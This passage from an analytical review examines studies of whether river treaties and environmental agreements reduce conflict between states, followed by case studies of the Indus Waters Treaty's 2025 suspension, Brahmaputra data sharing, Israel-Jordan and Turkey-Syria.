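About 67% of the events were friendly and 28% hostile. Only 37 events, or 2%, involved military action. These counts helped turn researchers away from the prediction of "water wars" that many writers made in the 1980s and 1990s. Using the database's longer record, Turgul and colleagues report that cooperation is still more common than conflict, although low-level conflict has risen slightly since 2000.

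A large majority of friendly events is weak evidence of peace, however. More than half of the events were only words, and even hostile governments talk more often than they fight. American and Soviet officials met far more often than their forces clashed, and the two states were rivals throughout. Yoffe and her co-authors also left out attacks on dams during wars fought for other reasons, as well as quarrels over borders and river islands. Those exclusions made sense for a study of water disputes, but they removed some of the events that matter most for judging whether two states are at peace.

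Their way of averaging events causes another problem. They stretched the scale so that extreme acts would count for more. A mildly friendly remark scores 1, a small military act −79.4, an extensive act of war −130.4 and a freshwater treaty +130.4. One treaty therefore cancels out one extensive act of war. For a pair of states, a year with one treaty and one small military act would average +25.5, which is better than the +19.8 for a scientific agreement.

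Yoffe and colleagues used these scores to test whether treaties made a difference. Pairs of states that eventually signed a treaty averaged 2.5 on the original scale in the years before their first one, and pairs that never signed averaged 2.6, so the signatories did not start out friendlier. Cooperation in the basin was higher than usual in the three years after a treaty. The contrast was clearest in basins with many dams, which averaged 4.2 with treaties and 2.5 without. The number of dams alone did not predict conflict. The researchers thought disputes arise when a river changes faster than the states' institutions can adapt, for example when an upstream government builds a dam and no treaty governs how much water it may hold back.

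The comparison between basins with dams is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers removed the score of each basin's first treaty, but states that had signed one often signed more, and each later treaty added another +6. Some of the extra cooperation may therefore be further treaties. The researchers also found that countries with friendlier relations in general were friendlier over water. General friendliness explained only 12% of the variation between countries, but wealth, population, dams and water scarcity explained less.

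### Strong treaties and weak ones

To find out whether a treaty's contents affect the risk of fighting, Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied the signatories of 315 river treaties. They gave each treaty one point for each of four features:

- Monitoring, which 47% of treaties provide for. The states collect and share data on the river, so when the flow drops, the downstream state can tell whether a drought or its neighbour is to blame.
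- Conflict management, in 35%. The states agree on a procedure for disagreements, which ranges from regular meetings of officials to binding arbitration.
- Enforcement, in 7%. The states agree how to punish violations, so that a penalty looks less like aggression and is less likely to provoke retaliation.
- Delegation, in 35%. The states give some authority to an international body, which may employ its own engineers.

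Tir and Stinnett followed each pair of states from the year after it signed a river treaty, using the most recent treaty if there were several. For each of the resulting 6,620 dyad-years (one pair observed for one year) between 1950 and 2000, they recorded whether a militarised dispute began. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no event, to separate the treaty's effect from those of trade, alliances, distance, relative power, democracy, wealth and the two states' positions on the river.

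Disputes were rarer where treaties had more features. The middle column below shows Tir and Stinnett's main estimates. The right-hand column shows their estimates from a second version of the model, which let the effect vary with the water supply.

| Features in the treaty | Fall in the risk of a dispute (headline estimate) | Fall at a typical level of water supply |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 16% |
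| Two | 42% | 29% |
| Three | 58% | 41% |
| Four | 71% | 50% |

The figures of 23%, 42%, 58% and 71% are probably too high, because they do not match the regression result on which Tir and Stinnett say they based them. That result is a coefficient of −0.173 per feature, which means that each feature multiplies the odds of a dispute by about 0.84. Four features would multiply the odds by about 0.5, so they could not reduce the risk by more than about half. The lower figures fit the coefficient almost exactly, but even these are uncertain. Given the coefficient's margin of error, the true effect of four features could be a fall of anywhere from about 16% to 70%.

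The estimate for four features also depends on very few treaties, since only 7% provide for enforcement and at most 7% can therefore have all four. It comes mostly from the assumption that a fourth feature helps as much as each of the first three.

All the states in this study had signed a treaty, so it compares strong treaties with weak ones and cannot show that states with a treaty fight less than states without one. The number of treaties each pair had signed had no detectable effect on disputes. If the results are right, a government that wants fewer clashes should prefer one treaty with inspectors and a dispute procedure to several vague ones.

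The disputes need not have been about water. The standard data do not record whether a river was involved, so a clash over fishing rights or a disputed island counts as much as one over a dam. Tir and Stinnett justify this by arguing that a quarrel over water can sour relations in general, and that managing it well can improve them. That may be true, but the result would look the same if states that already got on well were more willing to accept strong treaties.

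### Why members of river organisations had more disputes

Mitchell and Zawahri (2015) avoided this problem in *The effectiveness of treaty design in addressing water disputes* by starting with the Issue Correlates of War project's list of diplomatic disagreements over cross-border rivers. They examined which disagreements became militarised and which the states settled.

Treaty provisions for information exchange and enforcement worked best. Where states had agreed to these, a disagreement was less likely to become militarised and negotiations were more likely to resolve it. Enforcement provisions also made states more likely to accept help from a third party and to keep their agreements. But states that belonged to the same river basin organisation were more likely to have militarised disputes, and less open to third-party settlement, than states that did not, though they were more likely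 to reach an agreement when they negotiated peacefully.

This seems to contradict Tir and Stinnett, who count delegation to an international body as a feature that reduces disputes. But they did not estimate its effect separately. They added four treaty features into one score, which assumes that all four affect disputes in the same direction. A treaty with monitoring and enforcement scores two, and so does a treaty with an organisation and a dispute procedure. If monitoring prevents disputes and organisations do not, the score will still predict fewer disputes, and organisations will seem to prevent them too.

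River organisations may cause disputes, perhaps because regular meetings give states more occasions to disagree, but it is at least as plausible that states set up organisations on the rivers they expect to fight over. Mitchell and Zawahri could study only pairs that already disagreed about a river, so they would miss any organisation that prevented a disagreement from arising. The Issue Correlates of War researchers have also released river data for the Americas, northern and western Europe and the Middle East, but not for South Asia, where the Indus is.

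In *The Effectiveness of Joint Basin Institutions in Managing International Water Disputes*, Zawahri, Schmeier and McCracken (2025) compared how the Mekong River Commission, the Permanent Indus Commission and the Joint Water Committee for the Euphrates and Tigris handle conflict. They focused on data exchange and on procedures for notifying neighbours of new projects and for resolving conflicts, and concluded that these help at different stages of a dispute. This is plausible, since notification can help most before a dam is built, while arbitration is of little use until the states disagree.

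If they are right, a yearly count of disputes is a poor way to judge a commission. A commission that warns of every planned dam but cannot settle objections might prevent small disputes and fail in large ones. They also attribute part of the confusion in the field to researchers defining effectiveness differently. Their three cases can show which procedures officials used and when, but not how the same states would have behaved without a commission.

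### More cooperation without less conflict

In *Do treaties matter?*, Dinar, Katz and colleagues (2019) used the Basins at Risk events, by then extended to 2008, to compare basins with and without treaties, and the same basins before and after a treaty came into force. They found only limited evidence that having a treaty makes states more cooperative. Having more treaties was more clearly linked to cooperation, perhaps because later treaties fix the faults of earlier ones. When they looked at friendly and hostile events separately, they found no evidence that having one treaty or several reduced conflict.

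*Climate change and water variability* (2016), an earlier working paper by the same researchers using data from the same period, reported evidence that having a treaty promotes cooperation. The published article kept the finding about the number of treaties but was more cautious about the effect of having a treaty at all.

An average score hides the distinction between cooperation and conflict. Imagine two states that commit two hostile acts over their river each year, each worth −19.8 on the stretched scale, and two friendly acts, each worth +19.8. Their average is 0. They then sign a treaty that creates a joint committee, and its work adds four friendly acts a year while the two hostile acts continue. The average is now (6 × 19.8 − 2 × 19.8) ÷ 8 = 9.9, so the pair looks much more cooperative even though neither state has become less hostile.

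In practice, a treaty probably gives officials meetings to attend and projects to sign, which researchers record as cooperation. It probably does less to remove the reasons for hostility, such as an upstream government's plan to irrigate a desert. River treaties may therefore reliably give officials a way to talk without making militarised disputes rarer. Even the added cooperation can be one-sided. Turgul and colleagues discuss research on powerful states that use treaties to make an unequal division of water look cooperative.

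A treaty's success may also depend on conditions inside each country. Karreth and Tir (2017), in *International Agreement Design and the Moderating Role of Domestic Bureaucratic Quality*, studied water events from 1984 to 2006 and found that strong treaties led to notably more cooperation only where the member states had capable civil services. If a treaty limits how much water each country may take, for example, officials have to stop individual farmers from pumping more, even when the farmers complain to their member of parliament. If officials cannot resist that pressure, the country breaks the treaty even if its leaders want to keep it. Karreth and Tir give the example of the commission that Argentina and Uruguay created for the Uruguay River in 1975, which failed to settle their dispute over pulp mills in the early 2000s. By the usual ratings, neither country had a very effective civil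 service at the time.

Karreth and Tir's result affects how far the older estimates apply today. In 1960, a typical treaty outside North America and western Europe had at most one of the four features. By 2000, the typical treaty in most regions had more than two. Governments with weak civil services have thus adopted treaty designs that first worked on rivers such as the Rhine, and they cannot count on the same results. However, Karreth and Tir measured cooperation, so they did not test whether capable civil services also make armed disputes rarer.

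The studies disagree less once their samples and outcomes are side by side:

| Study | Which states | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tir and Stinnett | Signatories of river treaties | Any militarised dispute | Fewer where treaties have more features |
| Mitchell and Zawahri | Pairs already in disagreement over a river | Militarised disputes over the river, and settlements | Fewer militarised disputes with information exchange or enforcement, more among members of river organisations |
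| Dinar and colleagues | Pairs sharing a river, with or without treaties | Friendly and hostile events over water | More cooperation with more treaties, no fall in conflict |
| Karreth and Tir | Pairs sharing a river | Cooperation over water | Strong treaties help if civil services are capable |

The finding that more treaties do not mean less conflict agrees with Tir and Stinnett's result that the number of treaties makes no difference to disputes. Most of the hostile events that Dinar and colleagues counted were verbal, and a treaty might prevent shooting without preventing protests. A good dispute procedure could increase the number of formal complaints, because it gives governments somewhere to send them.

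The strongest evidence against a peaceful effect would be a study that compared similar pairs of states with and without strong treaties and found no difference in armed disputes over water. None of these studies did that. They had to rely on whichever states had chosen to sign.

### Who signs a treaty?

That choice can make treaties appear to reduce disputes even when they don't. In an invented example, 200 pairs of states share rivers. A hundred pairs are friendly, with a 2% risk of an armed dispute each year, and a hundred are hostile, with a 10% risk. Friendly states find it easier to agree, so 80 of the friendly pairs sign a treaty and only 20 of the hostile ones do. The treaty has no effect on the risk of a dispute.

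| | Disputes among friendly pairs | Disputes among hostile pairs | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs that signed | 80 × 2% = 1.6 | 20 × 10% = 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6% |
| 100 pairs that did not | 20 × 2% = 0.4 | 80 × 10% = 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.4% |

The signatories have 57% fewer disputes, but the treaty did nothing. The whole difference comes from which pairs signed. It disappears if a researcher compares friendly pairs only with other friendly pairs, because their risk is 2% with or without a treaty. A treaty doesn't change the risk for hostile pairs either.

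Researchers try to make this kind of comparison by controlling for alliances, trade, democracy and other signs of good relations. But much of what makes two governments hostile is not in any dataset. If the controls capture only half of the difference between friendly and hostile pairs, part of the false effect remains. The same problem affects comparisons between strong and weak treaties if friendlier states are more willing to let inspectors in.

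Tir and Stinnett reply that selection probably works the other way. States do not pay for inspectors and arbitrators unless they need them, so the strongest treaties should turn up on the most difficult rivers, and their estimates would then understate the treaties' benefit. Reversing the invented example shows why. Suppose that 80 hostile pairs and 20 friendly ones sign, and that the treaty halves the risk of a dispute. The signatories then have 80 × 5% + 20 × 1% = 4.2 disputes. The non-signatories, who are mostly friendly, have 20 × 10% + 80 × 2% = 3.6. A treaty that halves the risk appears to increase it by about 17%. This may be what happened with the river organisations in Mitchell and Zawahri's data.

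Tir and Stinnett reply with three pieces of evidence. Earlier studies by Tir and Stinnett, and by Tir and John Ackerman, found that two states' past disputes did not predict whether they would sign a river treaty or how many features it would have. The studies also found that water scarcity made states more likely to sign and to include more features. Tir and Stinnett then modelled the signing of treaties and the outbreak of disputes together, and report that the effect of treaty design remained.

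The evidence is enough to rule out the simplest version of the objection, that only states already on good terms sign treaties. Yoffe and colleagues' finding that future signatories and states that never signed had similar scores also supports this. But the evidence does not establish that hard cases attract stronger treaties. If past disputes do not predict a treaty's features, then hostile pairs are no more likely than friendly ones to choose a strong treaty, and there is no bias from this source. Water scarcity makes a treaty more useful, but two states short of water can still be on excellent terms.

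Past disputes may also be the wrong thing to check, because two states can have a terrible record when their leaders decide to change course. Israel and Jordan had fought wars and were formally enemies until 1994, when they signed a peace treaty with a detailed annex on water. A researcher who looked only at their record would classify them as a hard case. But their leaders had already decided to stop fighting, and disputes would probably have declined even with a much shorter annex. To detect this kind of selection, researchers would need to know how relations were changing when the states signed, which dispute records show poorly.

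The joint model of signing and fighting helps only if it includes a factor that affects whether states sign but does not otherwise affect whether they fight. Such a factor would work a little like a coin toss that determined which pairs of states signed treaties. It is hard to think of one for rivers. Water scarcity does not qualify, because Tir and Stinnett found that it makes disputes more likely. They mention the joint model's result without giving its estimates, so readers cannot judge how much it changed the answer.

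It is still reasonable to believe that a well-designed treaty reduces the risk of armed disputes by some amount. Tir and Stinnett found fewer disputes where treaties had more of the four features, but they did not test the features separately. Mitchell and Zawahri, using different data, found that river disputes were less likely to become militarised where treaties provided for information exchange or enforcement. Estimates of the size of the reduction, such as 50% and especially 71%, are much less certain.

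### Do environmental agreements help rivals reconcile?

Most states that share a river are not rivals, and a treaty between Belgium and the Netherlands is weak evidence about how one between enemies would work. Rivalries also account for more than 90% of wars between states since 1945, according to Ide.

Ide (2018), in *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, therefore studied only rivals, which removes the friendly pairs that distort the invented example. He examined agreements on shared water and cross-border nature reserves, counting only those that had few signatories, usually no more than four, and concrete provisions for exchange and cooperation. The outcome was reconciliation between the two rivals, a stronger form of peace than a year without a dispute.

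He first analyzed 3,164 dyad-years between 1946 and 2010 and found that rivals were significantly more likely to reconcile in the five years after they concluded an agreement. He then studied 20 cases using qualitative comparative analysis, which records which conditions were present in each case and looks for combinations that the successful cases share. Finally, he examined six cases in more depth to see whether the agreement had contributed to reconciliation as the statistical results suggested.

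Closer study changed how the statistical result should be read, because it found that agreements helped only where the two governments had already begun to reconcile and had no effect elsewhere. Even where agreements helped, they were usually not the most important cause. It also mattered that both countries were politically stable, that their governments paid attention to environmental problems, and that they had some tradition of working together on them.

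Ide writes that this kind of cooperation can "lock in" a reconciliation. A thaw between rivals is fragile, since it may depend on two leaders who could lose office or change their minds. An agreement gives other people a stake in the thaw. Officials on both sides have regular meetings and a budget, and a new government that wants to return to hostility has to end an arrangement that works. The agreement also gives leaders who favour peace an early success to show sceptics at home. None of this can happen if the leaders do not want a thaw, because they will not send anyone to the meetings with the authority to agree to anything.

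This finding makes the statistical link harder to interpret, as another invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 rival pairs are in a thaw, and that ten of these sign an agreement. Six of the ten pairs that signed reconcile, as do four of the ten that did not. Among the 80 pairs with no thaw, ten sign an agreement, but none of the 80 reconcile. The agreement thus raises the chance of reconciliation from 40% to 60% in a thaw and has no effect otherwise. But a researcher who cannot tell which pairs were in a thaw will see that 6 of the 20 pairs that signed reconciled (30%), against 4 of the 80 that did not sign (5%), so agreements will appear to make reconciliation six times as likely.

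Ide's statistical estimate is not necessarily inflated that much, but a correlation among rivals overstates what an agreement does unless the analysis accounts for thaws. His case studies are therefore at least as important as his regression. There are only six of them, though, and to show that an agreement made a thaw last, we would also want to see similar thaws that collapsed because there was no agreement. Other causes could also produce both the agreement and the reconciliation. Research on how rivalries end has pointed to new common threats, upheavals in the international system and recessions, any of which might make a government more willing to sign an agreement with an old enemy.

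States can sign agreements and do nothing, which is a weakness of counting agreements to measure cooperation. *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking* (Ide and Detges, 2018) instead counts friendly dealings over water, including scientific exchanges, economic support and statements of approval. It examines pairs of states that shared a river basin from 1956 to 2006, and places each pair on a five-step scale from severe rivalry to security community. Pairs with more friendly dealings over water in the previous ten years were more likely to move a step towards peace in any given year.

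The link was considerably stronger for pairs that were not in acute conflict. Among pairs in intense conflict, it was still positive but not statistically significant, meaning it could plausibly have arisen by chance. This does not prove that cooperation does nothing for bitter enemies, because these pairs are a small part of the sample and seldom move up the scale, and researchers need many such moves to detect a modest effect. But the claim has the least statistical support in the cases its advocates care about most.

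Ide and Detges also cannot fully rule out that reconciliation leads to water cooperation, rather than the reverse. Two governments that are growing friendlier will say kinder things about each other's policies in general, including on water. Looking back over ten years reduces this problem, but rivals often take longer than that to make peace. The results were weaker over five years than over ten, which could mean that cooperation works slowly, or that water officials notice relations improving long before the relationship changes category. Other factors, such as both states becoming democracies or the end of the Cold War, seemed to matter more.

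The case of El Salvador and Honduras illustrates how hard it is to tell whether cooperation over water eased a conflict. After more than a century of conflict over their border and some islands, the two countries began cooperating to protect shared water in the 1980s, notably through the Trifinio Plan of 1986. The conflict eased markedly in the 1990s, and some analysts have called the environmental work a catalyst. But El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992, and the International Court of Justice ruled on the disputed border and islands the same year. Ide and Detges point out that scholars who study the same cases of environmental cooperation often disagree about whether it affected wider relations.

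The importance of an existing tradition of cooperation makes it harder to conclude that agreements do nothing in a frozen rivalry. If rivals with such a tradition are more likely to turn a thaw into a lasting reconciliation, modest projects in the frozen years may have benefits that appear only much later, and a researcher who checks five or ten years after they begin will count them as failures. That would support the functionalists' hope that quiet cooperation leaves behind people and institutions for leaders to use. But rivals who can manage a tradition of cooperation may have been less hostile from the start, in which case the tradition would be a sign of a milder rivalry rather than a cause of its ending.

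## What happens to shared rivers when the states along them fight?

Statistical studies of river treaties compare many pairs of states but show little about what happens to a river commission once its members start fighting. The Indus is a good test because India and Pakistan were rivals when they signed their treaty and still are. The treaty stayed in force for almost 65 years, through three wars. In April 2025 India declared it was holding the treaty "in abeyance", and two weeks later the two countries were fighting again.

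### How the Indus treaty works

The 1947 partition of British India drew a border through one of the world's largest irrigation systems and left India in control of the headworks that fed some of Pakistan's canals. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab shut off the water to those canals for about five weeks. In 1951 David Lilienthal, an American who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed that engineers from both countries manage the basin as a single unit. The World Bank brought the engineers together, but they could not agree on a plan, and in 1954 the Bank proposed dividing the rivers instead.

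The Indus Waters Treaty of September 1960 gives India the three eastern rivers, the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi, and Pakistan the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 80% of the water. The western rivers cross Indian-administered territory first, so the treaty limits India's use of them. India may supply households, irrigate some land and generate electricity, but its power plants must follow detailed rules on how much water they hold back and where their outlets are. Pakistan had been irrigating large areas from the eastern rivers, so it spent a ten-year transition building canals and dams to replace that supply. India paid £62 million towards the work.

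The Court of Arbitration's *Award on Issues of General Interpretation of the Indus Waters Treaty* describes the Permanent Indus Commission, which oversees the treaty and has one commissioner from each country. The commissioners meet regularly, tour each other's works and study any problems that come up. Under the treaty, they also exchange daily readings of river flow. India has to notify Pakistan before it builds a power plant on a western river, so that Pakistan can object to the design. If the commissioners cannot settle an objection, certain technical questions can go to a neutral expert, an engineer, and any question can go to a court of arbitration made up of lawyers and engineers.

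The treaty requires much less cooperation than Lilienthal wanted. After joint management failed, the two governments settled for an arrangement in which each could run its own rivers without trusting the other very much. The treaty's long life is therefore weaker evidence for joint technical work than its admirers suggest.

### Through three wars

India and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir in 1965, five years after signing the Indus Waters Treaty. They fought again in 1971, when Bangladesh became independent, and in 1999 around Kargil, in the mountains above the Indus. Neither government renounced the treaty during any of these wars, and the Permanent Indus Commission survived all three. India paid its 1965 instalment towards Pakistan's new canals despite the war that year.

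The Commission did not prevent the wars, and it had no visible part in ending them. Soviet mediators brokered the settlement after the 1965 war, the 1971 war ended when Pakistan's army surrendered in Dhaka, and American pressure helped persuade Pakistan to withdraw from Kargil. The rivalry was as severe in 1999 as it had been in 1960.

The treaty worked better for disputes about water itself. When Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab, a neutral expert ruled on the design in 2007, and both governments accepted the result. When Pakistan objected to the Kishenganga plant, on a tributary of the Jhelum, India took part in an arbitration that ended in 2013. Between the two decisions, in 2008, Pakistani militants killed more than 160 people in an attack on Mumbai.

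The arrangement began to fail well before 2025. After militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at Uri in September 2016, India suspended the Commission's meetings, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi told officials that blood and water could not flow together. The Commission met again the following March, but its last meeting was in May 2022. India asked to renegotiate the treaty in 2023 and again in 2024.

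### Abeyance

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism", according to the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025). In a letter to Pakistan on 24 April, India gave further reasons, including population growth, the need for clean energy and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate. The two countries exchanged military strikes from 6 May until they agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. India did not restore the treaty after the ceasefire.

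Suspending the treaty was one of India's first steps in this crisis, before any strikes. The Week's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026), an Indian opinion article, describes the suspension more as a signal that terrorism and normal cooperation cannot coexist indefinitely than as a water dispute. Pakistan depends on the western rivers far more than India does, which gave India leverage instead of making both sides cautious.

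Pakistan says that India also interfered with the water. It gave the court flow records from the point where the Chenab enters Pakistan, with two episodes of unusual variation, one at the start of May 2025 and another that began at the end of the month. Pakistan attributed both to India emptying and refilling the reservoir at Baglihar, and cited jumps in the water's sediment. Pakistan's commissioner asked his Indian counterpart for an explanation on 27 May and had received no reply by mid-June. The court recorded these claims without ruling on them, and India has not put its side before the court.

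Since then India has let the rivers flow but stopped sharing data, according to a report by the news agency IANS, *India Rejects IWT Ruling, Cites Pakistan Delays* (2026). When floods threatened in August 2025, India warned Pakistan through its High Commission in Islamabad rather than through the Commission. India thus gave up the technical part of the arrangement, the readings and meetings.

### The arbitration

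The court case predates the crisis. In August 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to rule on the designs of the Kishenganga plant and a larger one, Ratle, on the Chenab. In October India asked for a neutral expert to consider essentially the same questions. The World Bank, which helps to appoint both, paused the two requests for more than five years, then let both proceed in 2022. India argues that the court is illegal because the treaty does not permit parallel proceedings, and it has never appeared before the court.

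| Date | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | It has the authority to hear the case. |
| 27 June 2025 | India's "abeyance" does not take that authority away. |
| 8 August 2025 | India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, and exceptions for power plants are narrow. |
| 15 May 2026 | The amount of water a plant may hold back must rest on a realistic forecast of how India will run it. |
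| 31 August 2026 | The treaty is fully in force, and India must limit construction at Ratle. |

The August 2025 award explains why India and Pakistan argue so much about dam design. According to *The Court of Arbitration Renders an Award on Issues of General Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides the court's secretariat, Pakistan feared during the original negotiations that India could release nearly all the water in a reservoir and then hold back a large volume while refilling it. The limits on low outlets and storage address this fear by restricting India's ability to use a dam against Pakistan, whatever India intends at the time.

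In the August 2026 award, the five arbitrators unanimously rejected every ground on which India might have suspended the treaty. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Only the two governments together can end or change the treaty, and sovereignty gives neither a right to drop it. Pakistan did not breach it by objecting to dams, since the treaty provides for objections, or by declining to renegotiate, since it has no obligation to do so. Population growth and the other changes India cited were either foreseeable in 1960 or too minor to alter the treaty's obligations radically. An armed conflict would not suspend the treaty either, because treaties of this kind continue to operate in wartime.

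The arbitrators held that even if India's accusation about terrorism were true, it would not be a material breach, because the treaty concerns only the use of the rivers. South Asian Voices (2025) had made a similar point soon after the suspension, noting that India did not accuse Pakistan of breaking the water-sharing rules. The legal dispute is therefore about whether two rivals can keep a technical agreement separate from the rest of their relationship. The court held that the law requires them to, while India argues that a treaty made in a spirit of goodwill cannot survive once that goodwill is gone.

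The court also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels on Ratle's dam wall and power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. Arab News reports that he should rule in July 2027. Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* reports that the court refused Pakistan's request to order India to return to full compliance while the treaty's status was undecided.

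India rejected the award the same day. Its foreign ministry said that the court's pronouncements would have no effect on Indian projects and that the treaty remained in abeyance, The Wire reported. The court cannot enforce its decision. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, told Krishnan (2026), in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, that the treaty would not be revived in its present form. Pakistani officials have repeatedly warned that they would treat any attempt to deny Pakistan its share of water as an act of war. Business Standard's *The river in between* (October 2026) described India's terms as unchanged.

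### Restraint, or no wish to use water as a weapon?

Many Indian officials and commentators describe the years before 2025 as six decades of restraint. India was upstream and thought the division of water was generous to Pakistan, yet it kept to the treaty through wars and terrorist attacks. The comparison with 1948 supports this reading. India shut canals that year, when there was no treaty, but did nothing similar during three wars after signing one. The best evidence comes from 2016, when Modi's government reviewed the treaty after the Uri attack, considered leaving it, and decided instead to use more of India's entitlement under it.

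On the other reading, the treaty lasted because neither side had much to gain from using water as a weapon. The full-scale fighting in 1965 and 1971 was over in a few weeks, too soon for a lost harvest to affect the outcome. India also had little ability to hold back water. The treaty allows it to store up to 3.6 million acre-feet on the western rivers, which is under 3% of the roughly 135 million acre-feet they carry a year, or about ten days of average flow. India has built only a small part of that storage. At Baglihar, the treaty allows 37.5 million cubic metres of storage for daily operation, roughly half a day of the Chenab's average flow. Krishnan quotes two analysts who say that India still cannot stop the western rivers, and that the dams and canals to do so would take years or decades to build.

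India has so little storage that it can change when water reaches Pakistan but not how much arrives over a season. A few dry days at sowing or a sudden release can still ruin a crop, but ruining crops would not have helped India in the fighting at Kargil or Dhaka.

The second reading explains the three wars better. The events of 2025 also support it, because the treaty did not stop an Indian government that wanted to use it as leverage. But this reading doesn't explain why India had so little storage. Poverty, difficult terrain and the politics of Kashmir contributed, as did the treaty's design rules and Pakistan's right to object, which delayed projects for years. The treaty's limits, agreed in advance, probably restrained India more than any goodwill its commissioners built up. If so, holding the treaty in abeyance will matter most over the coming decades, as India plans dams without those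 limits. Bhutta (2026), in *Hague court upends India's IWT move*, reports that India has already invited bids for hydropower projects on the Chenab.

Neither reading implies that the treaty reduced the rivalry. At most, it kept water from becoming another reason for war, which would still be a considerable achievement between two countries that have had nuclear weapons for much of that time. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, and the quarrel over the canals might have faded anyway once Pakistan had built its own.

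### Flood data on the Brahmaputra

The Brahmaputra rises in Tibet, where it is called the Yarlung Tsangpo, and flows downstream into India. India and China have no treaty dividing the river and have cooperated mainly by exchanging data. In June 2000 a dam formed by a landslide in Tibet burst, and the flood killed dozens of people in north-eastern India. Two years later China agreed to send India readings of water level, flow and rainfall from three Tibetan stations during the flood season. The governments renewed the arrangement in 2008 and 2013. By 2017 China was due to send readings twice a day from 15 May to 15 October.

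India received no Chinese hydrological data on the Brahmaputra during the 2017 flood season. On 16 June, a Chinese crew began building a road on the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim. Indian soldiers moved onto the plateau two days later to stop the work, and the two armies faced each other there until 28 August. India disclosed during the standoff that the data had not arrived. China blamed repairs at its stations, but Bangladeshi officials told the BBC in September that they were still receiving Chinese readings from the river.

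The first readings were due a month before the Doklam standoff began, which does not quite fit the view of many commentators that China withheld the data in retaliation for it. Relations were already poor. In April India had let the Dalai Lama visit Arunachal Pradesh, a state that China claims, and in mid-May it had stayed away from China's Belt and Road summit. China may have been responding to those slights, or the stations may really have needed repairs that officials were in no hurry to finish. Either way, there is no sign that the arrangement made either army more cautious at Doklam.

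China resumed sending data in 2018, as Modi and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping repaired relations. The agreement was still in force in June 2020, when soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley and at least 24 died. The governments did not renew it when it expired in June 2023, with troops still massed along the border. When relations improved again in August 2025, China agreed to share data in emergencies on humanitarian grounds. A month earlier, it had begun building a huge hydropower project on the river, not far upstream of India.

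Cooperation over the Brahmaputra followed political relations. China's river readings were useful for flood warnings, but China could withhold them with almost no harm to its own interests. The Indus arrangement was harder to abandon because both sides had obligations under it, a third party had brokered it, and Pakistan could take India to arbitration.

### Israel and Jordan: quiet talks before a peace

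Israel and Jordan were formally at war from 1948 to 1994. In the 1950s the American envoy Eric Johnston worked out a division of the Jordan basin's water that technical experts on both sides accepted, but Arab governments refused to endorse it. Israeli and Jordanian water officials nevertheless met secretly for years near the point where the Yarmouk joins the Jordan. These "picnic table" talks dealt with practical matters, such as clearing silt so that each side could draw its share.

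The meetings did not stop the two countries from fighting. Jordan joined the 1967 war and lost the West Bank. In 1969 Israel bombed Jordan's main irrigation canal, the East Ghor, in response to Palestinian attacks from Jordanian territory. The quiet that followed had more to do with Jordan's expulsion of the Palestinian armed groups in 1970 and 1971, and with King Hussein's secret meetings with Israeli leaders, than with water.

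The peace also had political causes. The 1991 Gulf War left Jordan isolated and short of money, and Israel's agreement with the Palestinians in September 1993 made it easier for an Arab government to sign its own. The officials who had met by the river then became useful in the negotiations. Munther Haddadin, who ran the Jordan Valley Authority during the talks of the 1980s, led Jordan's negotiators on water in the 1990s. Under the 1994 treaty, Israel takes an extra 20 million cubic metres from the Yarmouk in winter and returns the same amount to Jordan in summer, an exchange that depends on detailed knowledge of both systems.

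Of the cases here, this one best supports the functionalists' narrower claim that quiet cooperation produces people whom leaders can call on later. But that took about four decades, and the leaders had to choose peace first. We also cannot know how much longer the water negotiations would have taken if the negotiators had been strangers.

The treaty's water provisions have since come under strain, but as on the Indus, the older obligations have held up better than the newer cooperation. In November 2023 Jordan refused to sign a planned exchange of its solar power for Israeli desalinated water because of the war in Gaza, while Israel kept delivering the water it owed under the treaty.

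### Turkey and Syria: friendship after a threat of war

Turkey and Syria are often cited as another success because they went from the edge of war in 1998 to planning a joint dam a decade later. Water was one of their grievances for most of the 1980s and 1990s. Turkey was building large dams upstream on the Euphrates, and Syria was sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. In 1987 Turkey promised to let an average of at least 500 cubic metres of water per second cross the border. The two governments signed a security agreement at the same time, but Syria kept sheltering Öcalan. In January 1990 Turkey held back the Euphrates for about a month to start filling the Atatürk Dam.

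This linked water to terrorism, much as India is now trying to do, and it did not work. In October 1998, after Turkey had moved troops to the border and threatened to invade, Syria expelled Öcalan and agreed to stop supporting the PKK.

Cooperation over water grew after that concession. The two countries' development agencies signed an agreement on training and joint projects in 2001, and in 2009 the governments concluded dozens of accords, several of them on water. They also planned a Friendship Dam on the Orontes river, which Ide describes as a way for both leaderships to demonstrate their commitment to reconciliation. By then each government already believed that the other wanted better relations, so they learned little from the dam plan, but it showed their publics that the policy had changed.

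The leaders laid the dam's foundation stone in February 2011. The Syrian uprising began the next month, and by the end of the year Turkey was backing the opposition to President Bashar al-Assad. Ten years of agreements, professional networks and shared plans had given both governments something to lose, but Assad's survival and Turkey's decision to oppose him did not depend on the dam.

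## Has the SESAME synchrotron improved relations between its members?

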